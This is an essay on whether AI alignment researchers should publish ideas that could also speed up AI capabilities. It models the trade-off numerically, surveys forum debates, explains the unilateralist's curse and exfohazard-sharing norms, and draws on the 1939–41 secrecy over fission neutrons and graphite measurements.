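Let *D* be the number of days by which alignment finishes ahead of capabilities. For example, *D* is 300 if researchers learn how to align a superintelligence 300 days before anyone can build one, and −300 if they learn it 300 days after. Nobody knows *D*, so the model treats it as a random quantity with probability density *f*. The value *f*(0) is the probability per day at *D* = 0, when alignment and capabilities finish at the same time.

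Publishing an idea brings the alignment finish *a* days closer and the capabilities finish *c* days closer, so *D* changes by *a* − *c*. This changes who finishes first only if *D* was already so close to zero that the shift carries it across. For small shifts,

change in the chance that *D* > 0 ≈ *f*(0) × (*a* − *c*)

Suppose *D* is equally likely to be anywhere from 9,000 days behind to 1,000 days ahead. Alignment then has a 10 percent chance of finishing first, and *f*(0) is 1/10,000 per day. An idea that sets alignment back by a net ten days lowers that chance from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

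Because *f*(0) can't be negative, it affects only the size of the change. Whether publishing does good or harm depends on *a* − *c*, which is Leake's test.

Publishing the half page of notes saves alignment 10 days for certain, because other safety researchers can study a running agent sooner. It saves capabilities 60 days with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing. The expected change in *D* is 10 − 60*q* days, which is zero when *q* is 1/6, or about 17 percent. She should publish if *q* is below that and withhold the notes if it is above.

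The notes are incomplete, and a large system would need one more heuristic that she hasn't found. So two things have to happen before the notes do any harm. A capabilities team has to take up the idea, and the team then has to find the missing piece:

*q* = (chance that a team takes it up) × (chance that the team finds the missing heuristic)

Suppose the chance that a team takes up the idea is 0.4. If the missing heuristic is hard to find, and the team has a 0.3 chance of finding it, then *q* is 0.12 and publishing gains 2.8 days on average. If it is easier, and the chance is 0.6, then *q* is 0.24 and publishing loses 4.4 days on average. The notes are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how hard it would be for someone else to solve a problem that the author hasn't solved.

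The decision also depends on how soon others would find the idea independently. If capabilities teams would find it within 20 days, publishing can save them at most 20 days, and the break-even value of *q* rises to 1/2. Even the easier heuristic then favours publishing. Because rediscovery time can change the decision, it is worth checking the historical record to see how soon rivals actually find such ideas.

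Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues for withholding some ideas because others will rediscover them. In a comment on 307th's post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), he considers an interesting idea that would be important if true. He reasons that if it is true, people will have to discover it on the way to AGI, so someone else will publish it sooner or later. He can keep thinking about it privately until then and talk freely afterwards. He calls withholding a clear win in such cases.

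Byrnes's conclusion differs from the model's because he assumes that publishing would help alignment little. If the author can keep using the idea herself, and few other alignment researchers are waiting for it, publishing may save alignment research 2 days instead of 10. The last row of the table shows the effect.

| Situation | Days saved for alignment | Days saved for capabilities, if it works | *q* | Expected change in *D* |
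| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing heuristic is hard | 10 | 60 | 0.12 | +2.8 |
| Missing heuristic is easier | 10 | 60 | 0.24 | −4.4 |
| Easier, but rivals find the idea within 20 days | 10 | 20 | 0.24 | +5.2 |
| The same, and the author can use it privately | 2 | 20 | 0.24 | −2.8 |

If others are likely to rediscover an idea, publishing it and withholding it both do less harm, so the likelihood of rediscovery isn't enough to decide whether to publish. A researcher also has to ask who else working on alignment would use the idea before it is rediscovered.

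The model supports part of what Leake says about small effects. If there is an even chance that the shortcut is worthless to everybody, the expected savings halve on both sides and the sign of the net effect stays the same. "It probably won't matter" is therefore no excuse when it applies equally to both sides. But *q* multiplies only the harm, so a researcher who says her idea is unlikely to help capabilities in particular is making a claim that could change the sign. Leake's reply doesn't answer that claim.

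Her point about the ship that has partly sailed also affects *q*, which should count only the extra chance that publication creates. If capabilities teams already have a 30 percent chance of taking up the idea from an old paper, and the post would raise that to 34 percent, the number to put into *q* is 0.04.

### What the model leaves out

The model makes the strong assumption that a day of faster alignment and a day of faster capabilities have equal and opposite effects. Slower progress might also be good for reasons other than whether alignment is finished before capabilities. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three reasons, and *D* covers only ordering.

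*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post by someone then new to the field, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of how much good and harm safety research does as a whole. He guesses that between 1 and 10 percent of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He also guesses that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good, because other useful preparation is under way and also needs time. Multiplied together, these guesses put the harm at 1 to 10 percent of the good.

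In the worked example, Christiano's factor of ten would cut the break-even value of *q* from 1/6 to 1/60, and both versions of the notes would have to stay private. Yet he favours safety research overall because he thinks its side effects are small. He estimates that work that speeds up safety by 100 days speeds up capabilities by at most one day. The notes with the hard heuristic would speed up capabilities by an expected 72 days for every 100 days they speed up safety. The idea in the example is therefore far more dangerous than he thinks the average safety project is, and a researcher should have a specific reason to believe her own work is that dangerous.

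The model also omits a more ordinary possibility, which is that the idea may be wrong. A reader might spot a flaw in the shortcut in an afternoon, whereas the author might lose six months to it. *The Security Mindset* describes how people inconsistently tell themselves that an idea could really matter for alignment while they are developing it, and that it probably isn't that good when they want to post it. Whoever fills in the model should assume the same quality of idea on both sides.

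Publishing also helps the field in ways that don't depend on any one result. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered whether to publish research into the computations inside neural networks. Researchers outside small private circles can build on published work. Newcomers need publications to get noticed, and academics need them for their careers. People also write more carefully when they expect strangers to read the result. The 10 days don't include any of these benefits, and for a beginner they may be most of the benefit of publishing.

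Hobbhahn and Chan also think their kind of research is probably useful for capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. That would make Leake's test hard to apply to individual ideas. If *c* rises and falls with *a*, an author can't identify the safe ideas by how much they help alignment. A commenter on their post compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. He expected people to learn only years after publication which insights had favoured alignment.

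Waiting also has option value. A researcher who withholds the notes today can publish them next month, but she can't take them back once they are out. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that even if she deleted every copy from the internet, someone might remember the method and rebuild it.

Suppose the researcher thinks the missing heuristic is 70 percent likely to be hard and 30 percent likely to be easy. Averaged over both cases, *q* is 0.156. Publishing now gains 10 − 9.36 days, or 0.64, which is positive, so by the simple test she should publish. But suppose she could find out which case she is in, and doing so would use up one of the 10 days. She would then publish only if the heuristic is hard, and her expected gain would be 0.7 × (9 − 7.2), or 1.26 days, about twice the gain from publishing now.

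Waiting is worth this much only if the researcher learns something in the meantime; otherwise she has just lost time. But if she tests the shortcut, she may create the most hazardous information herself. One of Leake's critics, writing as leogao, thinks that high-level ideas are worth little on their own because there are so many of them, and that the valuable part is knowing which are correct.

The model also assumes that only one person is deciding. When several people have the same idea and any of them can post it, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

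### Work that has to be done in order

In *a note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees with researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because the alignment progress they count doesn't address what is holding alignment back.

His example is deliberately crude. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among many people, so 180 researchers could finish them in 5 years. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, alignment is finished a year before it arrives. Someone then offers to complete all 900 divisible years at once, in exchange for bringing AGI 2 years closer. If the offer is accepted, AGI arrives in 24 years, a year before alignment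 is finished, because the four problems still take 25 years.

In the model, the offer has an *a* of zero. Ninety percent of the work gets done, but the finish date doesn't change because it depends on the 25-year problems. So the researcher with the notes should ask whether her shortcut would shorten the slowest part of alignment, rather than how many hours it would save her colleagues.

Soares counts theoretical work among the slow parts, especially work that depends on finding the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for years to rethink the subject. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up learning a half-right theory before anyone can think beyond it. Observing how existing systems behave can be faster, since many people can do it at the same time.

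The half page does badly by this standard. A small running agent mostly lets people do experiments, which are easy to divide among researchers. The theorem behind the shortcut may be on the slow path, but she could publish the theorem without the shortcut.

Soares is nevertheless more favourable to agent foundations than to most alignment research, and would like more people to work on it. Its progress is mostly slow and sequential. He also thinks that if these researchers accidentally revealed a breakthrough, machine learning engineers would be less likely to rush to use it, because their attention is elsewhere, which is a reason to expect a low *q*. His support depends on the researchers not publishing large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer. Unusual research rarely shortens the time to AGI, but when it does it may shorten it a lot, because nobody else was about to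 have the same idea. A 1.2 percent chance of speeding up capabilities by 600 days has the same expected effect, 7.2 days, as a 12 percent chance of speeding them up by 60 days.

Readers of the note found several gaps in the argument. One asked whether building AGI might have a sequential part too. If it does, an idea brings AGI closer only if it shortens that part, and researchers who advance the divisible part of both fields do little harm. The same reader guessed that Soares would say AGI needs few sequential steps, if any. Another pointed out that nobody knows in advance which problems are the slow ones, and people may have to do the divisible work to find out. A third thought the argument persuasive only if success means a complete theory of alignment. If rough practical methods are good enough to align the next system, and that system can help align the one after it, alignment may not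 include a problem that takes 25 years to solve.

How long sequential work takes also depends on the tools. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers have to identify, make and test improvements over several rounds. Hiring more engineers doesn't remove the wait between rounds, but an accurate simulator might, by letting them test many changes at once. Epoch AI also mentions teams of AI agents that divide a project among themselves. Such tools might shorten some of Soares's 25-year problems. Capabilities researchers would have the same tools, so their work would speed up too, and it isn't obvious which side would gain.

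Whether alignment has such a long sequential part is still an open question. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* lists as its first crucial question whether the field needs 10 to 30 years of serial research.

If it does, and AGI is only a few years off, the case for withholding is weaker. Alignment would be decades behind, so *D* would almost certainly be far below zero and *f*(0) would be close to nothing. Sixty days either way could hardly change the outcome. A small delay would matter only if somebody might halt AI development for long enough for alignment to roughly catch up. The sequential-work argument is therefore strongest when AGI is some decades away, or when a long pause is a real possibility.

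### How likely is the harm?

The post *The Security Mindset* adapted Christiano's estimate to single publications. It told readers to compare how many researchers would use the work for alignment and for capabilities, how much progress each group would make with it, and how much good and harm would follow. It conceded that hard numbers were essentially impossible to get, and suggested that if the answer depended on one of these unknowns turning out well, perhaps the work wasn't safe to share openly. In reply, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher on mechanistic interpretability, the kind of work that Hobbhahn and Chan discuss, argued that newcomers worry far too much about these hazards.

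Nanda replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He said the belief that one's work may matter for alignment is motivating and also very likely wrong, which is how people improve. Fear of doing accidental harm makes beginners anxious and drives some out of the field. Another commenter agreed, despite believing that alignment researchers had done major damage by speeding up capabilities. This commenter thought the people to worry about were those who had been in the field for some time and had made headway on the broader problems of AGI.

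The newcomer answered that publishing research in the mistaken belief that it is great does no harm, whereas mistakenly assuming that a beginner's work must be safe to publish could have irreversible consequences. The newcomer added that a quick assessment would take only a few minutes and that a more experienced researcher could check it. Nanda thought that the assessment involved "ridiculously hard questions" which he would struggle to answer about his own work. He would also publish fewer blog posts if he had to run each one past a senior researcher first. He said that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, and that the newcomer still had to show that the consequences of publishing the research would be large.

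He is right about that, and the option-value example shows why. Waiting was valuable there because an early release might have meant losing several days. If *q* were a hundredth of its assumed value, waiting would protect almost nothing, even though the post would be just as permanent.

The newcomer later added a note at the top of the post, accepting Nanda's criticism. The newcomer wrote that they had been too new to judge how hazardous a piece of research might be, and that being determined never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had held back their own progress. This is only one person's change of mind, but the slowed progress is the kind of drawback Nanda had described. In the original exchange, the newcomer had also raised a separate worry, that a half-successful alignment technique might lead to a future with a great deal of suffering. Questions about *q* aren't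 relevant to that worry, since the harm would come from alignment researchers using the idea as intended.

Nanda gave a fuller statement to Hobbhahn and Chan, who collected opinions from several researchers. He doesn't dismiss the danger for established researchers, and thinks it is worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of how models work. He doesn't think it is worth tracing indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, because doing so is too hard and paralysing. He cares more about which research people choose to do, because someone whose result would be harmful to publish could probably have worked on something better.

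This is less reassuring for agent theory than for interpretability, because Nanda sets aside the indirect effects that worried Soares in his comparison with probability theory. But Nanda's advice fits the half page of notes well enough, because a shortcut for running an agent is a fairly direct form of help.

Critics of Leake gave reasons to think that *q* is usually small, and these apply to both of its factors. Leogao said that it is very hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities much, and also very hard to persuade anyone of them without a strong reputation, since everyone already has their own agenda. Another commenter added that most capabilities work consists of experiments to test whether an insight is true, and that capabilities researchers will not listen to someone who hasn't done any. Byrnes has similarly argued that somebody has probably already proposed the right new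 approach to AI, and nobody noticed. A random person who proposes it again is probably harmless, but a leader of the field who proposes it in a keynote speech may not be.

Hobbhahn and Chan agree that a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm. They also warn that impact is heavy-tailed: a few results account for most of the good and most of the harm. A researcher who has safely published five minor results has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Because *q* is close to zero for most authors but not for a few, the average is a poor guide for someone with a specific reason to think she is one of the few.

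People's feelings also distort the estimate. The writer 307th thinks that fear makes researchers skeptical of uncertain benefits and credulous about uncertain harms. These researchers doubt that a worried capabilities researcher lends credibility to the case for caution, but they readily believe that one paper brings disaster closer, though both causal chains are equally tenuous. Vanity may also raise *q*, since it is flattering to have an idea too dangerous to share. But an author who badly wants to publish has an incentive to guess low.

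Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* is also cautious, but much milder than Leake's post. He wanted people to accept that open research involves a trade-off, and left open how to resolve it. Nanda doesn't deny the trade-off, but thinks the chance of harm is too small to govern what most people do, especially beginners.

Leake can't treat this as a side issue, because the direction she cares about is the sign of 10 − 60*q*, which nobody can work out without a figure for *q*. Her rule that only direction matters is sound for someone who already knows that an idea helps capabilities more, but the researcher with the notes doesn't know that. If the researcher is unknown and has run no experiments, the chance that a capabilities team takes up her half page might be 0.02 instead of 0.4. Then, even if the team were certain to find the missing heuristic, *q* would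 be only 0.02, and publishing would gain 8.8 days. If she is a prominent researcher whose posts the companies read, 0.4 may be too low.

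## When several researchers hold the same idea

So far, the researcher with the half page of notes has decided alone whether to publish. Suppose instead that five researchers have each found the same shortcut, that any of them could post it, and that all of them care only about the common good. If the shortcut is harmful, four of them may see this and keep quiet, but it still gets out if the fifth thinks it is safe and posts it.

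*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

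### Why one optimist is enough

In the paper's model, each person's estimate of an idea's value is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Each person publishes if her estimate is above zero.

Let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly judges a harmful idea to be safe. All *N* people get it right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

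chance that at least one person publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 20 percent, the chance is 67 percent with five people and 89 percent with ten. The risk can remain high even when each party has good judgement. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the hypothetical example of ten organisations that each judge a plan correctly 90 percent of the time. By the same formula, the chance that at least one of them approves a harmful plan is 65 percent.

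Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the five estimates may be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The curse is worst for ideas that are only somewhat harmful. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the idea is safe to release, and with four people the chance that at least one releases it is about even. If the harm is three times as large as a typical error, the chance of release is only about 1 percent even with ten people. So the curse matters more for something like the half page, whose value nobody can estimate well, than for an obviously disastrous idea.

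### When people make the same mistakes

Researchers who study agents read the same forum and often the same few papers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each of five researchers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful idea safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that the idea gets out is 67 percent. If half the time they all rely on the same argument and reach the same verdict, it falls to 44 percent. For ten researchers, it falls from 89 percent to 55 percent. If they always rely on the same argument, the chance is 20 percent however many researchers there are.

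But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If the five judge independently, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a harmful idea is about 6 percent. The chance rises to 13 percent if they share an argument half the time, and to 20 percent if they always do, which makes a vote no better than asking one of them. A comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90 percent of people take their view of some topic from the same guru. Their view looks like a consensus, although only one person has thought about it.

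*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), cites a result that some correlation between votes need not make a majority less reliable. Still, a researcher who has four colleagues on her side should find out how many of them reached that view independently.

A bias that everyone shares is a separate problem, because it would affect even one person deciding alone. If everyone leans towards caution, the unilateralist's curse may help by offsetting that bias. Bostrom and his co-authors suspect that this is rare, but it might apply to the anxious newcomers Neel Nanda describes.

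### What the remedies require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The paper offers several ways to achieve this, all of which are harder when nobody can describe the idea freely.

The five researchers could talk before any of them publishes. If they pooled what they know, they might agree, and their joint estimate would be better than any one person's. But they may not know about each other, and the paper acknowledges that sharing the information may itself be what is in dispute. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who write about biological risks, complain that the cry of "Info hazard!" ends a discussion without argument, since the reasons for silence may be hazardous too. Competition makes people even less likely to consult each other. *Inoculating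 science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that current scientific incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice.

The researcher can safely discuss part of the question. For example, she can ask how often companies take up ideas from the forum without mentioning the shortcut. That rate affects *q*, the chance that her notes speed up capabilities. But she can't ask how hard the missing heuristic would be to find without saying what it is for.

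A researcher who can't talk to the others with the same idea can raise her own threshold and publish only if the idea looks clearly good. Her choice changes the outcome only if nobody else publishes, so she should ask what the idea is worth given that everyone else who had it kept quiet, presumably because they thought less of it than she does. In the paper's numerical example, a person deciding alone should publish if her estimate of the idea's value is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four, where 1 is the size of a typical error in the estimate.

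*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* identifies a further complication in this reasoning. If the other four would publish whenever they thought the idea good, their silence means that all four disagree with her, and she should keep quiet. But if all five reason this way, they will all be silent whatever they think. Their silence then reveals nothing, and each of them should go back to trusting her own judgement. They can avoid this circle if each person who likes the idea publishes it only some of the time.

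Suppose that useful and harmful ideas are equally common, each of the five researchers misjudges either kind 20 percent of the time, and both mistakes are equally bad. Under the post's formula, each researcher who thinks the idea is good should publish it with a probability of about 44 percent. This lowers the chance that a harmful idea is published from 67 percent to 37 percent, and the chance stays close to 37 percent in larger groups that follow the formula.

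A researcher can raise the threshold without disclosing anything, but she needs to know how many others hold the idea, how reliable they are and whether they follow the same rule. She probably doesn't know these things, and asking around would reveal that there is something to find. People can learn to reason like this. For example, the post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid impressively rationally. But a firm can bid many times and see how its purchases turn out, whereas a researcher may face such a choice only once or twice and never learn whether she was right.

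The last remedy is for each researcher to follow a decision made by the group, or by one member of it, whether or not they agree. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of the five may publish, a harmful idea is published 20 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, because only that person's error matters. A majority vote lowers this to about 6 percent.

However, Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper that outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it, and that telling them would make the vote pointless. They suggest an imaginary vote instead, in which the researcher pictures other people knowing the idea and asks whether a majority of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. The method's reliability depends on how well she can predict other people's views, and she may overestimate how many agree with her.

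If only the people who hold the idea can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the research too dangerous to pursue. Anyone who follows Tamsin Leake's advice to stop thinking about AI may therefore lose their vote.

A group decision is useless if someone ignores it. Crawford and colleagues recount that a virus that kills rabbits began to spread in New Zealand in 1997, after the government had refused to approve it. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in. An organisation can at least hold its own staff to a decision and bring in outside reviewers, as Conjecture does, but researchers who have never heard of each other have nobody to appoint reviewers.

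### Whether people should conform at all

History gives some reason to doubt the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The 2016 version omits that example but keeps the one about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

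*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects a general rule of deference in most areas because people already conform too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and such a rule would slow progress further. Someone who wants a researcher to stay silent should therefore point to a specific harm. The post accepts that sharing weapons technology warrants special caution, but says that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there.

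In reply to the historical objection, Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential for other reasons, but may no longer be needed now that science gives prizes for originality. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for conformity stronger in a forum where people post casually than in a circle where everyone is already afraid to post.

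In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often manage the curse already. Suppose a researcher uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, even though rivals are screening molecules too, because many later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong says the curse matters most where no such protection exists: when there is a small chance of extreme harm, when regulation is weak and when the technology is new. He thought future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of 2016 did not.

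One difference between the half page and the molecule supports his exception. A regulator can stop a drug at the last stage of testing, and the molecule then does no harm. But if a company tests an agent built on the shortcut and decides not to release it, the shortcut is still on the forum for another company to try.

### When anyone can veto

A group can fail in the opposite way if publication requires everyone's consent. One person who wrongly believes a useful idea is harmful can suppress it, just as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr could return if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused.

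The table compares several rules for a group of five, again assuming that each person misjudges a useful or a harmful idea 20 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful idea gets out | Chance that a useful idea stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| Anyone can publish, but each raises her own threshold | 37% | 11% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 6% |
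| Four of the five must approve | 0.7% | 26% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

Giving everyone a veto almost eliminates harmful releases, but it also blocks two out of three useful ideas. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful release is than the loss of a useful idea. Each researcher is four times as likely to approve a useful idea as a harmful one, and four times as likely to reject a harmful idea as a useful one. One rejection cancels one approval, so four approvals and one rejection give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, that the idea is useful. The group should therefore let one objector block an idea only if a harmful release is more than 64 times as bad as losing a useful idea. If it is between 4 and 64 times as bad, the best rule is to require four approvals. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, a simple majority is best.

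These thresholds assume that the researchers judge independently. If all five rely on the same source, even unanimous approval counts as only one judgement and gives odds of 4 to 1.

The group can reverse a veto but not a publication. A mistaken veto may be hard to notice, though. The harm from a bad release may eventually become visible, but nobody sees the work that other researchers would have done with a vetoed idea. An objector who worries about this can use the threshold remedy in reverse, and ask how harmful the idea is likely to be given that the other four all want to publish it. Her veto also binds only the group, so an outsider who finds the same shortcut can still publish it.

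### Ruthenis's rule for passing ideas on

Talking to colleagues first would be safer if they could be relied on not to publish the idea. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposed that researchers should not pass on information that is an exfohazard according to another researcher's model of AI risk, even if they reject that model. A model here is a person's account of how AI could become dangerous.

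According to Ruthenis, these models differ so much that one researcher's model may look ridiculous to another. Some model is closest to the truth, but nobody knows which, and it probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone. If all researchers feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless under their own model, either the truly dangerous information leaks with the rest, or researchers protect it by talking only to people who already agree with them, and the field splits into echo chambers.

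Suppose the researcher with the notes is deciding whether to show them to a colleague who thinks agent theory has nothing to do with real AI. He would find the shortcut trivial and would happily publish a post explaining why it doesn't matter. If she expects that, she won't show him the notes, and she loses the reader most likely to tell her there is nothing to hide. Under Ruthenis's rule, he can tell her the shortcut doesn't matter, but he can't publish the rebuttal, because it would have to describe the shortcut.

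The rule covers only ideas that people know purely because another alignment researcher told them. They may still talk about an idea if they knew it already or if their own research later leads them to it. As a result, telling someone an exfohazard should not make that person more likely to spread it. Without this limit, anyone could stop others from discussing a subject by calling it an exfohazard. Ruthenis gives the example of a stranger in the street who announces that birds are an exfohazard, after which the listener could never mention birds again.

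Ruthenis claims only that this makes it "mostly safe" to confide in people. A listener can still use the idea to speed up his own research. He may also drift towards the same topic because of what he heard, rediscover the idea and believe he found it independently.

One commenter observed that the rule is standard policy for any secret. Someone replied that it is still worth stating because an exfohazard looks like a claim about the world, and a listener who thinks the claim is false may conclude that there is no secret to keep. With a personal secret, people naturally ask the owner before repeating it, because it is sensitive if the owner feels that it is.

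Another commenter wanted the duty to stay silent to expire. If someone told him an idea he would have found within a week, he thought they should be able to keep him silent for only a week. He would apply the same rule when someone drew his attention to something he already knew but would not have thought about so soon. He was unsure how well this would work in practice.

The sharpest objection was that the rule gives power to people outside the conversation. Suppose Alice tells a colleague about her alignment research, and Bob thinks the research is exfohazardous. The rule seems to forbid the colleague to mention it, because he knows about it only from Alice and Bob considers it hazardous. The objector called this "a terrible policy" because almost everything is exfohazardous according to somebody.

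A commenter named Tamsin, apparently Leake, replied that the rule depends on who told the colleague. Alice did, so only her model counts, not Bob's. The objector endorsed that version but thought it added nothing to the ordinary rule against repeating what people tell you in confidence, and suspected that Ruthenis meant something stronger. Ruthenis confirmed Tamsin's reading and blamed the ambiguity of natural language.

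The objector then apologised and offered a clearer wording: if someone who thinks an idea is exfohazardous tells you about it, and you would not otherwise have known it before time *t*, you must not tell anyone before *t*. This settles Bob's case, because he never told the colleague anything. The new wording differs slightly from the rule in the post. Ruthenis's escape clause applies once the listener has actually found the idea himself, while the new wording frees him once he would have found it without being told. Nobody can observe when that would have happened, because he has already been told.

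The new wording also has a weakness that the objector did not mention. Suppose the researcher shows her notes to five colleagues, and each honestly estimates how long it would have taken to find the shortcut alone. One says a year, three say six months and the last says three weeks. The last colleague may post it after three weeks, so the timing again depends on the most optimistic estimate. She can avoid this by agreeing on a posting date with each colleague before sharing the notes.

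## What past cases show about publishing and withholding

To decide whether to publish, the researcher has to guess how long other people would take to find the shortcut themselves and how much faster AI companies would move if she published it. Physicists faced the first question in 1939, when some of them tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret, and historians can now compare what each country knew and when. Evidence on the second question comes mostly from one piece of safety research that OpenAI turned into a product, and people still disagree about what would have happened without it.

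### Szilard, Joliot and the fission neutrons

In December 1938 physicists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might produce enough energy to power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about such reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries should show dangerous results only to each other, although the mechanisms he was considering at the time would not have worked.

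In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he rightly believed to be working on fission. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard suggested that perhaps someone should take steps to prevent publication and promised to send a cable if anyone agreed on any. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group reported that fission releases neutrons.

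Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing by the middle of that month. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality and at first rejected Szilard's idea, but he agreed to have the *Physical Review* hold their papers. After the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

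On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a Washington group also working on fission promised their support. The French refused, and on 7 April they submitted a paper estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It was published on 22 April. Weart credits this paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

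Joliot had several reasons to refuse. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he would have trouble raising money for nuclear power if somebody else published first. He doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and he expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American press release had also wrongly stated that the Washington group had reported the same neutrons.

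Weart found that only Joliot's and Fermi's groups were doing this kind of experiment, though both men believed that laboratories everywhere were chasing the result. The common argument that someone else will publish anyway was therefore only partly right. Fermi's group at Columbia had the first result within weeks, so the French could not have kept it secret by themselves. But the two groups together might have kept the second result quiet for some time, and the French refused partly because they imagined many rivals. An agent theorist who assumes that dozens of people are about to post the shortcut she found could be making the same mistake.

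### The graphite measurement

Secrecy worked better the following year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was low enough to make graphite, a form of carbon, look promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But Fermi kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had hesitated over the neutron papers a year earlier, asked him to.

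In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite's neutron absorption in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure than Enrico Fermi's unpublished one. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The historian Spencer Weart thought the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi had published.

That would make the graphite figure the best example of a withheld number that mattered. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) think it mattered much less. For *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they went back to the German wartime reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data.

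Physicists express absorption as an area, in millibarns, and a bigger area means a nucleus is more likely to capture a neutron. The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Werner Heisenberg predicted 3.0 in 1939, and Fermi also got 3.0, though Park and colleagues think this was luck, because his experiment had errors. When American physicists repeated the experiment in 1942, they got 4.9. Bothe got 7.5, plus or minus 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

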